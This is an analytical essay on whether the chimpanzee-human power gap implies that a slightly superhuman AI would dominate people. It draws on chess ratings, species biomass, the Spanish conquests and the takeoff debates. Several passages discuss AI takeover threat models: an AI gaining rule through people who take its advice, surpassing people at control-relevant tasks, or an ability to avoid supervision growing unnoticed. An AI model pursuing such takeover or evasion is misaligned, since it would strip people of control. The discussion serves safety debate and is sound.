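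Chess programs passed human level without any great change of pace. The best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had 1631 points in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Rybka had 2902 in 2006, a gain of 58 points a year. The leader in July 2020 had 3558, a further gain of 47 points a year.

Vinding also uses chess to question how much room lies above humans. He cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3600, only some 700 points above Carlsen's record. An early beginner is about 2,500 points below that record, so the human range would take up most of a chart of chess ability.

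Today's programs have ratings well above 3600. Pohl (2026), who tests chess programs, rates Stockfish 19 at 3905 and a development version from November at 3920. These ratings can't be used to predict how Carlsen, rated 2804, would score against Stockfish (the difference would imply about 0.2 percent), because Elo ratings describe only differences among players who compete with one another. Adding 500 points to every rating on a list would change none of its predictions. Programs now play almost entirely against other programs, so their scale isn't tied to the human one. Pohl simply sets Stockfish 19 at 3905, and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to avoid confusion.

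An engine's rating depends on the list. Stockfish 18 is rated 3875 on Pohl's list, while *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates it 4093 and 3829 on two lists for chess variants. Ratings also depend on the opening positions. Pohl uses openings meant to reduce draws, but 63 percent of the 39,000 games were still drawn. White won 14,243 and Black won 41. Balanced openings would presumably produce more draws and smaller rating gaps.

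The new ratings therefore don't refute Vinding's estimate, but the ceiling proves less than he suggests. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the limit at around 4000 because he believes chess is a draw when both sides play well enough. A program that can always hold a draw will never lose to a better one. A scientist looking for a drug has no opponent who can force a draw, so a better mind could keep gaining. Chess is therefore poor evidence about headroom in general, though it is good evidence that people can differ enormously in one skill.

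### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he put AI's passage between the two levels at less than 7 percent of the field's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also said he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the subject, which was apparently about how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

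His readers disagreed about how much this conceded. Some pointed out that the essay compares humans with all possible minds, so a slow passage through the human range would not count against it. Yudkowsky then explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He had not been discussing the space above Einstein, and his view of it stayed the same.

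The claim about speed still mattered a great deal, because predictions that AI would overpower humanity with almost no warning relied on it. In 2008 he had expected that AI would at some point improve dramatically over weeks or even hours. Over five years, companies have time to sell products, researchers have time to study systems that are useful but not yet superhuman, and governments have time to pass laws.

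Some of his defenders attribute the slow passage to how language models are trained, not to the width of the human range. They argue that training on human writing quickly brings a model to roughly an ordinary person's level, but that going further requires better data or new methods, which are harder to find. This is plausible, but it implies that progress should slow near the human level, whereas measures such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete have continued to rise at least as fast as before.

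Recent crossings have been much quicker than the ones AI Impacts recorded. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can figure out how an unfamiliar environment works. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to the company's models, and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

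Neither case covers the whole human range. In forecasting, the AI systems started some way below the professionals, who are near the top of the range, and caught up with them. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not require Einstein's ability. Mathematics comes closer. If AI reached the village idiot's level in 2024, as Yudkowsky suggests, it took about two years to get from there to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That is far longer than the weeks he once imagined, but far shorter than the 49 years it took in chess.

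The human range cannot have shrunk since the 1950s, so the difference must come mainly from the pace of development and the choice of task:

crossing time = width of the range / speed of progress

A range of 2,000 chess points takes about 34 years to cross at 58 points a year, but only about three and a half years at ten times that speed. Long crossings in the past therefore do not guarantee long ones in future, and a fast crossing in 2026 does not prove that Yudkowsky's chart was right about the width of the range.

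### Whether there is a line at all

The dispute assumes that minds can be placed along a single line. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and consider it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. There are very many of both, and there is no natural way to list them or decide how much each should count. Any single score therefore depends on how someone chooses to weight them, and other weights can be just as reasonable.

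Suppose that a typical professional scores 100 in each of mathematics, long-term planning and repairing machines by hand, and that an AI scores 400, 90 and 20. With equal weights, the AI averages 170 and looks far above human. If mathematics counts for 10 percent, planning for 30 and repair for 60, the same scores average 79. Their geometric mean, which penalizes a very low score more heavily, is about 90.

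Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect real AI systems to have uneven profiles of this kind. They call such systems "strange" intelligences, in contrast to the "familiar" human pattern. A generally excellent image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, an error no person would make. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, one strange mistake does not place an AI system far below humans, though it might seem to if intelligence were a line.

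Their argument is stronger against the spacing on Yudkowsky's chart than against the order, because almost any sensible choice of weights will put people above mice. Weights matter most when two minds are each better at different things, as is likely when AI systems are close to human level overall.

"Slightly superhuman" is then an incomplete description. The AI in the example is superhuman on one weighting and subhuman on two others, and its advantage in mathematics is more than slight. Someone who predicts that a slightly superhuman AI would dominate people has to specify which abilities it would surpass them in, by how much, and whether people or other machines could make up for its weaknesses. As Russell's reply to Kelly suggests, an AI could take control by surpassing people at just the tasks that control depends on, and it might do so without ever resembling a person. The philosopher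 Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that anyone waiting for AI to act just like a human before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard.

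## What species dominance is and what produced it

*Species dominance* means a species' capacity to determine what happens to other species and to its environment. Knowing what human dominance consists of and how humans gained it helps identify the abilities it depends on. Biologists more often measure things that are easier to count, and humans rank far from first on some of these measures.

### Numbers and mass

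Earth has about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each of its eight billion people, as Fayle and Klimes (2022) report in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*. Soil holds about 10¹⁹ mites, springtails and other arthropods, according to Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*. Earth also has about 10³⁰ bacteria and archaea (another kind of single-celled microbe), according to BioNumbers' *Number of cells of bacteria and archaea estimated to inhabit Earth*.

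Mass allows a fairer comparison between large and small creatures. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates how much carbon each group of living things contains. The table uses its figures, except for the ant data, which come from a 2022 study that Fayle and Klimes discuss.

| Group | Mass (millions of tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450,000 |
| Bacteria | 70,000 |
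| Arthropods | about 1,000 |
| Fish | 700 |
| Livestock | 100 |
| Humans | 60 |
| Antarctic krill (one species) | 50 |
| Ants | 12 |
| Wild mammals | 7 |

Humans make up about 0.01 percent of total biomass. Some of the figures are very uncertain. The bacteria figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, and earlier estimates for ants ranged from 5 to 100 million tonnes, so ants may turn out to weigh more than people. Fayle and Klimes expect the ant figure to rise as researchers sample more soil and treetops.

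Humans make up a much larger share of mammal biomass, at 36 percent. Their livestock and pets make up 59 percent and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). This lead over wild mammals is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and domesticated animals combined. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, and people and their animals about 1,100 million.

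### Land, energy and other species' survival

In 2020, people farmed, grazed, logged or built on 84 million of the world's 132 million square kilometres of land, according to *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025). This total is on the high side, because more than half of it is grazing land, which includes open land not assigned to any other category.

The share of plant growth that people take is a better measure, since nearly all land animals ultimately live on plants:

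human share = (growth harvested + growth lost by converting land) / (growth without people)

This is (10.3 + 1.4)/62.3 in billions of tonnes of carbon a year, or 19 percent, which is a very large share for one species. On cropland the share is 68 percent, even though crops worldwide grow more than wild plants would in the same places. Older methods gave higher totals, including the classic estimate of about a third cited in *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss*.

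Humans also use fuel, which no other animal does. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) estimate that human transport uses about 300 times as much energy as wild land mammals and birds use to move. But fish use about as much energy to swim as humans use for all their transport.

The human lead is clearest in effects on other species, and no other living species threatens so many. People catch or kill 14,663 of 46,755 vertebrate species, or 31 percent, as Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) report in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*. People use only about 55 percent of these for food and keep many of the rest as pets. When Darimont and colleagues compared people with 19 other predators over the same territory, people took 5 to 300 times as many species, including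 every species that jaguars eat. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) lists 48,646 of 172,620 assessed species as threatened with extinction, though the assessed species are not a random sample.

### The measure the AI argument needs

Mass is the wrong measure of dominance. Cattle make up 38 percent of the mass of all mammals, slightly more than people do, but people decide when cattle breed, what they eat and when they die. Cattle have so much mass because people have power over them. An AI system could have great power with no living mass.

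The chimpanzee-human argument is about power, which is also different from having large effects because power requires aims. More than two billion years ago, bacteria changed the conditions for all later life by adding oxygen to the atmosphere, but they did not aim to do so. Humans would die without bacteria, but bacteria do not choose what happens to humans.

One way to assess power is to ask how much each side's future depends on the other's choices. The dependence between people and chimpanzees is almost entirely on the chimpanzees' side, and the AI argument requires that kind of control.

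By this standard, human dominance is real but incomplete. Many extinctions show human influence more than control, because nobody wanted the species to disappear. People have also tried for generations to get rid of rats and mosquitoes, and have failed almost everywhere. Small animals that breed quickly and hide well are much harder to control than apes.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

The forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds no sign that the most intelligent animal in an area usually controls the rest. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions without controlling either, and these less intelligent animals quite often kill them. This suggests that greater intelligence does not generally bring the kind of control humans have. The essay concludes that humans probably crossed some qualitative divide, and that whether a similar divide lies between humans and AI is an open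 question.

Intelligence seems to be a poor predictor of control among animals other than humans. In the mammal survey described earlier, species with relatively large brains tended to be at greater risk of extinction. Ants live on almost all land outside the polar regions, though their brains are far smaller than a mouse's.

Several commenters on the essay try to identify the divide. One places it at the point where an animal can make better weapons than other animals are born with. Until then, a large brain's disadvantages may outweigh its benefits. Another thinks shelter and stored food came first and made better weapons possible.

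A third reply uses the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists devised to explain why animals often avoid serious fights. Two animals want something worth *V*. A Hawk fights for it and a Dove retreats from a Hawk. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury that costs *C*. If *C* is larger than *V*, the population settles at

share of Hawks = *V*/*C*

With *V* = 2 and *C* = 10, a fifth of the animals are Hawks. The commenter uses the Hawk-Dove game to argue that the more intelligent side doesn't necessarily win. A driver who obviously can't steer will win a game of chicken against a clever opponent, because the opponent's best response is to swerve.

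The same game may also explain why weapons could make such a sudden difference. If a spear reduces a hunter's expected loss from a fight from 10 to 1, fighting becomes worthwhile whatever the other animal does, and the other animal does best to retreat. A modest improvement in a weapon changes the outcome completely if it brings the expected loss below the value of winning, and changes little otherwise. This could explain why chimpanzees gain so little control over leopards from being more intelligent, while people with spears gained a great deal.

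Other commenters emphasize accumulated knowledge and cooperation in large groups. One notes that ants already cooperate on a large scale and can imagine them winning if they had bigger brains. All these proposals fit the history, so the leopard case gives no reason to prefer one over another, but it does show that more intelligence doesn't always bring more control.

### Before farming

Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Humans lived without farms for about 96 percent of their history, and without cities or writing for even longer. One commenter asks why, if humans are so intelligent, they took more than 100,000 years to learn to grow plants.

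There were few people for most of that time. *Circling the drain* puts the human population 11,000 years ago at about 4 million. If there were then one to two million chimpanzees, as there were before their recent decline, there were only two to four people for each chimpanzee. Today there are more than 17,000.

Growth also sped up greatly. If the species began with only 10,000 people, it doubled once every 33,000 years on average before reaching 4 million, and more slowly if it began with more. The population then doubled about every 1,350 years until it reached one billion, and about every 67 years as it grew from one billion to eight billion over roughly two centuries. Brains stayed about the same size while growth accelerated, so something other than brain size must have changed.

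In a passage quoted in replies to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the writer David Chapman says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that significant technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago.

The disappearance of large animals counts against this. Bar-On and colleagues report that about half of all land mammal species over 40 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and that human activity contributed. Much of this happened before farming. Four million people averaging 50 kilograms would have weighed 0.2 million tonnes, about 0.2 percent of the total weight of all land mammals at the time. Chimpanzees have never had comparable effects on other large animals, or spread from tropical Africa to the Arctic as people did.

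Researchers disagree about how much of the loss climate change caused. Hunters, however, would not have needed to kill many animals at once to wipe out a species. If hunting made a slow-breeding population shrink by 1 percent a year, one million animals would fall to about 43 in a thousand years (1,000,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Nobody would have noticed the decline within a lifetime. The extinctions therefore show that people could kill large animals very effectively, but they are weaker evidence of power, since the hunters presumably did not want to lose their prey.

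The total mass of wild land mammals is a rough measure of how human effects grew. The figures for past dates come from Our World in Data, and the current figure comes from the 2025 study by Rosenberg and colleagues.

| Period | Change in mass (million tonnes) | Loss per thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 10,000 years ago | 120 to 90 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 years ago to 1850 | 90 to 50 | 4 |
| 1850 to today | 50 to 20 | about 170 |

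The earliest figure is the least reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues think wild mammals had about ten times their present mass before the extinctions, which would imply about 200 million tonnes on land instead of 120. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that many people who use such figures have ignored their uncertainty. Even if the early loss was 110 million tonnes, it averaged 1.2 million tonnes per thousand years, still the slowest rate in the table.

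People with modern brains did not always reduce the animal populations around them, either. *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers* describes computer simulations based on the food webs of the Sanak islands in the North Pacific. Adding a human-like hunter that ate many kinds of prey, but none of them heavily, led to about 4 extinctions on average among 41 species, compared with about 8 when the hunter fed heavily on half of its possible prey. Outside of simulations, Darimont and colleagues note that Indigenous communities harvested Pacific herring for thousands of years before industrial fishing caused rapid collapses.

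Humans therefore had considerable power before farming, more than Chapman allows, but far less than they have today.

### Hands, fire and fuel

Early humans also had advantages other than their brains. Their hands let them make tools, and throwing let them wound an animal from outside its reach. Fire kept predators away and made more food digestible, but an animal living underwater could not light one even if it were as intelligent as a person. One commenter on the essay notes that elephants and killer whales pass on learned behaviour but may have the wrong bodies for discovering fire and farming.

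Darimont and colleagues connect the human diet with meat-eating, cognition and tool use, and think that people were able to develop their weapons because of unusual abilities to reason and to hunt together. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* attributes most of the ways humans have changed the environment to accumulated culture. Farming then supported many more people, and domesticated animals gave them muscle power, fertilizer and a way of turning grass into food.

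Fuel brought an even faster change. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the distance people travel each year, multiplied by their mass, has grown 40-fold since 1850. Humanity's total mass has grown about eightfold by the Weizmann Institute's figures, so the distance traveled per kilogram has grown about fivefold. Engines account for most of that movement, and walking for only about a seventh. People made this change by learning to use coal and oil, without having better brains than their great-grandparents.

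It would be a mistake to divide the credit between cognition and these other causes as if they simply added up. Suppose that power is the product of three factors, and that brains, hands and inherited knowledge each multiply it by 10:

power = 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

Removing just one of the three causes, brains, hands or knowledge, would cut power to 100, a loss of 90 percent. Someone could therefore truthfully credit 90 percent of human power to each. Yudkowsky compares the causes to a portfolio, in which a larger return on shares leaves less to credit to bonds. The comparison works only if the causes add up independently, so it fails when one enables another, as when people need a brain to design a spear and hands to make it.

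It is more useful to ask which factor most limited power at a given time, meaning the one whose increase would have raised power most if everything else had stayed the same. The answer can change over time. Chimpanzees live in groups and have hands that can grasp tools, so early in human evolution the main limit was probably cognition, including the ability to learn from others. Later, cognition was no longer the main limit. People in several separate parts of the world took up farming within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, although their ancestors had long had similar brains. This suggests that climate had been a major obstacle.

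### Cortés and Pizarro

Groups of people can also differ hugely in power without differing in natural ability. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three examples from the early sixteenth century to argue that a small force with a small advantage can sometimes conquer a large region quickly. He concludes that a small AI system could take over the world more easily than many people assume.

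Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519. Kokotajlo puts his force at about 500 men, while Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* lists 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec empire had several million inhabitants, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage, defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and was then driven out of the capital with heavy losses. He returned with many more allies and captured it in 1521.

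Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He seized its emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months before having him killed. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572, and during one rebellion the Inca leader Manco Inca destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

Kokotajlo thinks that steel, horses and guns alone cannot explain these victories. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo tentatively suggests that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. Pizarro, for example, seems to have copied Cortés's method of taking the ruler hostage.

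Historians usually give much more weight to local allies and epidemics. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards fought in the final assault on Tenochtitlán beside 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards were only about 1 percent of their side. The Tlaxcalans and other allies had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs and saw themselves as winning a local war with foreign help. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

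Smallpox reached Mexico during the campaign. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a chapter of a history textbook, attributes the fall of the capital as much to smallpox as to Spanish arms and strategy. Kokotajlo answers that Cortés had made much progress before the disease became important, and that it also killed his allies. But the Spaniards had some immunity, and the deaths among their allies made those allies easier to dominate afterwards. In the Inca empire, an epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving sons fought a civil war over the succession.

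An epidemic that kills half of an empire's people may destroy far more than half of its ability to act. For example, if an order has to pass through four officials, and disease has killed half of all officials and nobody has replaced them, only one order in 16 (0.5⁴) will arrive.

Kokotajlo's third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, avoids this problem because neither plague nor civil war played a part. By 1513 he had captured important ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. However, he had local allies, better ships and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he aimed to control trade rather than rule whole empires. His success is good evidence that a small force can take important positions, but weaker evidence that it can take everything.

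Disease could also hinder Europeans. Malaria and other illnesses kept them out of most of tropical Africa's interior until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine. The conquerors had the same kind of brain in both places, so immunity affected who could conquer whom.

The conquests both weaken and support the chimpanzee-human argument. If groups with equally good brains can differ so much in power, a large gap in power is not reliable evidence of a large gap in brains. But small advantages in knowledge, experience or tools can have enormous consequences, especially when the weaker side is divided. Kokotajlo imagines that people who take an AI's advice defeat those who do not, until the AI is the real ruler. An AI could gain power by recruiting people, whereas early humans could not have recruited chimpanzee allies and did not need any to dominate chimpanzees.

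### In what sense human dominance is cognitive

Cognition explains the difference between chimpanzees and humans better than it explains the differences between groups of humans. One way to check this is to see whether a group can use what it seemed to be missing once others supply it. The Polar Inuit adopted kayaks and fishing spears as soon as migrants taught them to make both. Indigenous peoples of the Great Plains became expert riders within a few generations of getting horses from the Spanish. These groups had lacked particular tools, animals or knowledge, but not the ability to use them.

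Chimpanzees have long lived near farms and raided crops, but they have not begun to plant any. Their hands could push a seed into soil, and they have seen fields full of food, so the most likely obstacle is their limited ability to understand, plan and learn from others. In this sense human dominance is cognitive, because human minds can take up and improve almost any source of power that becomes available. How much power that ability brought depended on whether there were already crops, horses or engines to use, and for nearly all of human history there were none.

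## How much one evolutionary case can show about AI

Only one species on Earth has built engines and computers. The chimpanzee-human argument involves two inferences, and either could be wrong. The first draws a general relationship between cognitive ability and power from this single case. The second applies that relationship to machines, which people design and train, whereas natural selection produced human brains.

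### What the gap can distinguish

Bayes' rule specifies how much an observation should change someone's beliefs. It multiplies the starting probability of each view by the probability of the observation if that view were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The table applies the rule to the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees, using invented numbers.

| View | Starting probability | Chance of the observed gap | Product | New probability |
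|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to intelligence are large and repeatable | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 36% |
| Returns were large once | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 | 54% |
| Intelligence brings little power | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% |

The gap is evidence against the view that intelligence brings little power, by a factor of nine to one. It doesn't change the odds of repeatable returns against one-time returns, which are two to three before and after. Someone who finds repeatable returns more likely after learning about chimpanzees is reasoning correctly, but the whole increase comes from the little-power view becoming less likely. Even if the gap had ruled that view out, the probability of repeatable returns could have risen only to 40 percent.

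Deciding between repeatable and one-time returns requires an observation that is more likely under one than the other. One candidate is Carlsmith's point that the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. Suppose the probability of this was 0.3 if returns are repeatable and 0.9 if they are one-time. The observation would then favour one-time returns by three to one. A defender of repeatable returns could answer that steep returns begin only near the human level, which would fit the observation equally well. But then nobody could use the apes to work out where the steep returns end.

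### The species that asks the question

Anyone who compares apes with AI belongs to a species that gained enormous power, since it has computers. This would be true whether ape-like animals went on to build a technological civilization on half of the planets where they live or on only one in a billion. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is some evidence that planets with such civilizations are common.

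This selection effect weakens the nine-to-one figure. Even if intelligence usually brought little power, a few intelligent species might become powerful through luck, useful hands or a mild climate, and only those species would produce people who write about AI. The chance of their seeing a large gap would then be higher than 0.1. If that chance were 0.45, the gap would be evidence of only two to one against the little-power view, and the probability of that view would fall from 50 percent to 33 instead of 10. The way people use thinking, for example to design a dam, is better evidence that it brings power.

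The selection effect also makes it harder to tell how difficult the human step was. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky infers from human evolution that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can bring ability in many new fields at once, because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. But a small change can be hard to find, just as a safe's combination is hard to guess even though it is only a few digits long. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah raises the possibility that one extraordinarily lucky mutation changed 50 things at once and that culture required all of them. He doesn't think anyone is arguing for this, but the selection effect would explain why we observe the result of such an unlikely event. Human evolution shows that minds like ours are possible, but not how easily an ordinary search would find one.

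The extinction of humanity's closest relatives also distorts the comparison. Neanderthals made stone tools and hunted large animals until they died out about 40,000 years ago. If they and other early humans had survived, people might see a series of species with powers between those of chimpanzees and modern humans, instead of one large gap.

### What natural selection favoured

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* against expecting a similar jump in AI, because progress tends to be smooth in whatever a process selects for but can be very abrupt in everything else. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, and being better at science or at accumulating culture would have helped little with either. Selection cannot favour a skill on the grounds that distant descendants will need it. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even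 when the group gains a lot. Once conditions changed and these skills brought more offspring, they could improve quickly. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so Christiano expects it to grow more steadily.

Shah compares this to a student who takes up abstract algebra after years of studying physics and learns it much faster than a beginner would. The student's ability in algebra jumps, while their ability in physics, which they had been working on all along, grows smoothly.

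Christiano also points out that the probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Let *p* be the probability that someone would have given his explanation before considering the human jump, and suppose that the explanation makes the jump certain even if intelligence is much like other technologies. The jump then had a chance of at least *p* if intelligence is ordinary, and of at most 1 if intelligence is special, so

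strength of the evidence that intelligence is special ≤ 1/*p*

The human case favours the view that intelligence is special by at most two to one if *p* is 0.5, but by as much as 20 to one if *p* is 0.05. Yudkowsky replies that theories which explain away the few awkward cases often do not deserve a high starting probability.

He also thinks that chimpanzees cannot build a nuclear plant because they lack generality, not for the reason Christiano gives. Human brains evolved to chip hand axes and outwit other people, yet they could also master nuclear physics and metallurgy without further changes to the brain. If natural selection happened to produce such a general design, AI developers might too. Progress can also be uneven when developers are aiming at a goal. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance even though its developers were trying to make it play well.

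AlphaGo is a good counterexample to a strict rule that progress is always smooth, but Christiano claims only that smooth progress is more likely. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo expects him to cite evidence from AI Impacts that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies. Ngo also suggests looking for other jumps in evolution, such as the appearance of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups appeared in a fairly short time. If evolution often produces jumps unrelated to thinking, the human jump is weaker evidence that intelligence is special.

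### Improvements that developers overlook

Ngo's main reply in the 2020 post is that developers can also overlook simple, powerful changes. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, AI researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks, which the leading AI systems now depend on. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

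An overlooked idea can have a larger effect the later someone finds it, because more computing power is available by then. Suppose results grow with the square root of computing power under the old method and in direct proportion to it under the new one. With 100 units of computing power, the discovery raises results from 10 to 100, a tenfold gain. With 10,000 units, it raises them from 100 to 10,000, a hundredfold gain. Ngo thinks this pattern has become more plausible as researchers rely less on specialized knowledge of each task. If computing power could instead make up for missing insights, its steady growth would make progress smoother.

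Developers may also be unable to select for exactly what they want. A model's skill at predicting the next word is easier to measure than its skill at research, so developers may train it on prediction and hope that other skills follow, as happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Those skills would be by-products, as technology was for early humans, and could appear just as suddenly.

Shah answers that progress should be continuous even if people search as badly as natural selection does, as long as they keep judging AI systems by their usefulness. This is a good reply for abilities that companies test and sell, but a weaker one for abilities that nobody tests, such as avoiding supervision, which could grow unnoticed while the product improved smoothly.

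Ngo put a 50 percent chance on simple changes having been able to make chimpanzees much better at culture, and only a 30 percent chance on people continually pursuing every simple, powerful improvement to AI. One commenter multiplied the two, which gives Christiano's argument a 15 percent chance of being right if it requires both. But Ngo became only slightly more confident in a very fast takeoff, partly because such a narrow argument leaves out most of the relevant considerations. The 30 percent estimate is also for a stricter condition than Christiano's argument needs, because progress could be fairly smooth even if developers missed a few improvements.

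### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had a specific cause that AI development lacks. The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's term for a possible moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not.

In Pope's account, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. If a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that natural selection makes. Even if culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of this learning, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Humans could therefore advance very quickly once they could pass on enough of what they learned, without any sudden improvement in their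 brains.

AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, not millions of small models that they soon delete, so they do not throw away nearly all of their systems' learning in this way. They often train a new model from scratch, but reusing the earlier work would save little. If each model uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + …). No single change could therefore give AI a comparable sudden gain by preserving learning that is now wasted.

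The 100,000-fold figure is a rough guide at best, because it counts every update in a brain as useful knowledge. Humans had culture for hundreds of thousands of years before farming, but their numbers grew very slowly for most of that time, so being able to pass on learning was not enough to make progress fast. Chimpanzees can also learn skills from one another, so some of what they learn outlasts them.

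Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that even a well-understood case can be evidence. If civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, he argues, people would reasonably expect more gradual progress from AI, so the sudden human rise should make them expect less gradual progress. Pope answers that the human jump was nearly certain given how evolution works, whether or not intelligence tends to jump in general. The limit of 1/*p* also applies here. Someone who is 90 percent sure of Pope's explanation should treat the human case as at most 1.1-to-one evidence that intelligence tends to jump in general, while someone who is 50 percent sure could go as high as two to one. Pope's claim of "no evidence" is therefore nearly right only for people who are almost certain of his explanation.

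In the best published reply, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) disputes the explanation itself. He argues that passing on ideas is only part of what makes culture grow, because people also have to tell good ideas from bad ones and keep building on the good ones. In his example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data.

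Byrnes accepted that language models are closer to humans than to other animals in how much information they can take in. But he argued that the models available to the public in January 2025 could not yet build on their own judgements to any significant degree. A model might detect a mistake during a conversation without its knowledge permanently changing, whereas scientists correct the textbooks their successors learn from. If this ability made human progress so fast, AI could still make a similar jump when it acquires the ability. Byrnes had already proposed, in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that getting this kind of learning to work stably in language models could lead to a fast takeoff.

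In his answer to Mowshowitz, Pope agrees that a system can improve by producing many answers, scoring them and training on the best. He expects this to go furthest in chess and mathematics, where a program can reliably tell who won or whether a proof is correct. In most other fields, he thinks, the scores eventually stop reflecting quality and progress stalls. Byrnes replies that people's judgement can itself improve with practice, as mathematicians' judgement did long before they had programs to check proofs.

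The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle this disagreement, because both men expected AI to do well where a program can check the answers. A better test would be whether AI systems can keep improving their own theories in a field such as economics, where evidence comes slowly and is ambiguous.

Pope thinks AI could cause a fast takeoff by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the human one. Mowshowitz considers both processes very similar to people teaching one another, and argues that many copies of a human-level researcher working at machine speed could accelerate progress enormously. AI now does a substantial share of the research at leading companies. Evidence from those companies is a better guide to how much AI could speed up research than the history of apes, because it comes from the process itself.

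### How AI differs from early humans

Yudkowsky lists several advantages that AI systems have over early humans, including faster thought and access to their own code. Early humans had advantages that AI systems may lack. The table shows how each difference affects the conclusion that a modest cognitive gain over humans could bring an AI vast power.

| Difference | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|
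| AI systems can copy themselves quickly | Strengthens it, because one improvement can spread to millions of copies |
| AI systems can think faster than people | Strengthens it, except where they must wait for experiments or for people |
| AI systems can run on more hardware and help rewrite their own code | Strengthens it, because early humans could not redesign their brains |
| AI systems start with the written record | Strengthens it for power, but weakens the case for a sudden jump |
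| Early humans had hands and could feed themselves and reproduce | Weakens it while AI systems need people to build and power their machines |
| Early humans kept learning throughout their lives | Weakens it for systems that cannot do so, but leaves room for a later jump |
| Early humans faced no species that could inspect or retrain them | Weakens it if people use their control well |

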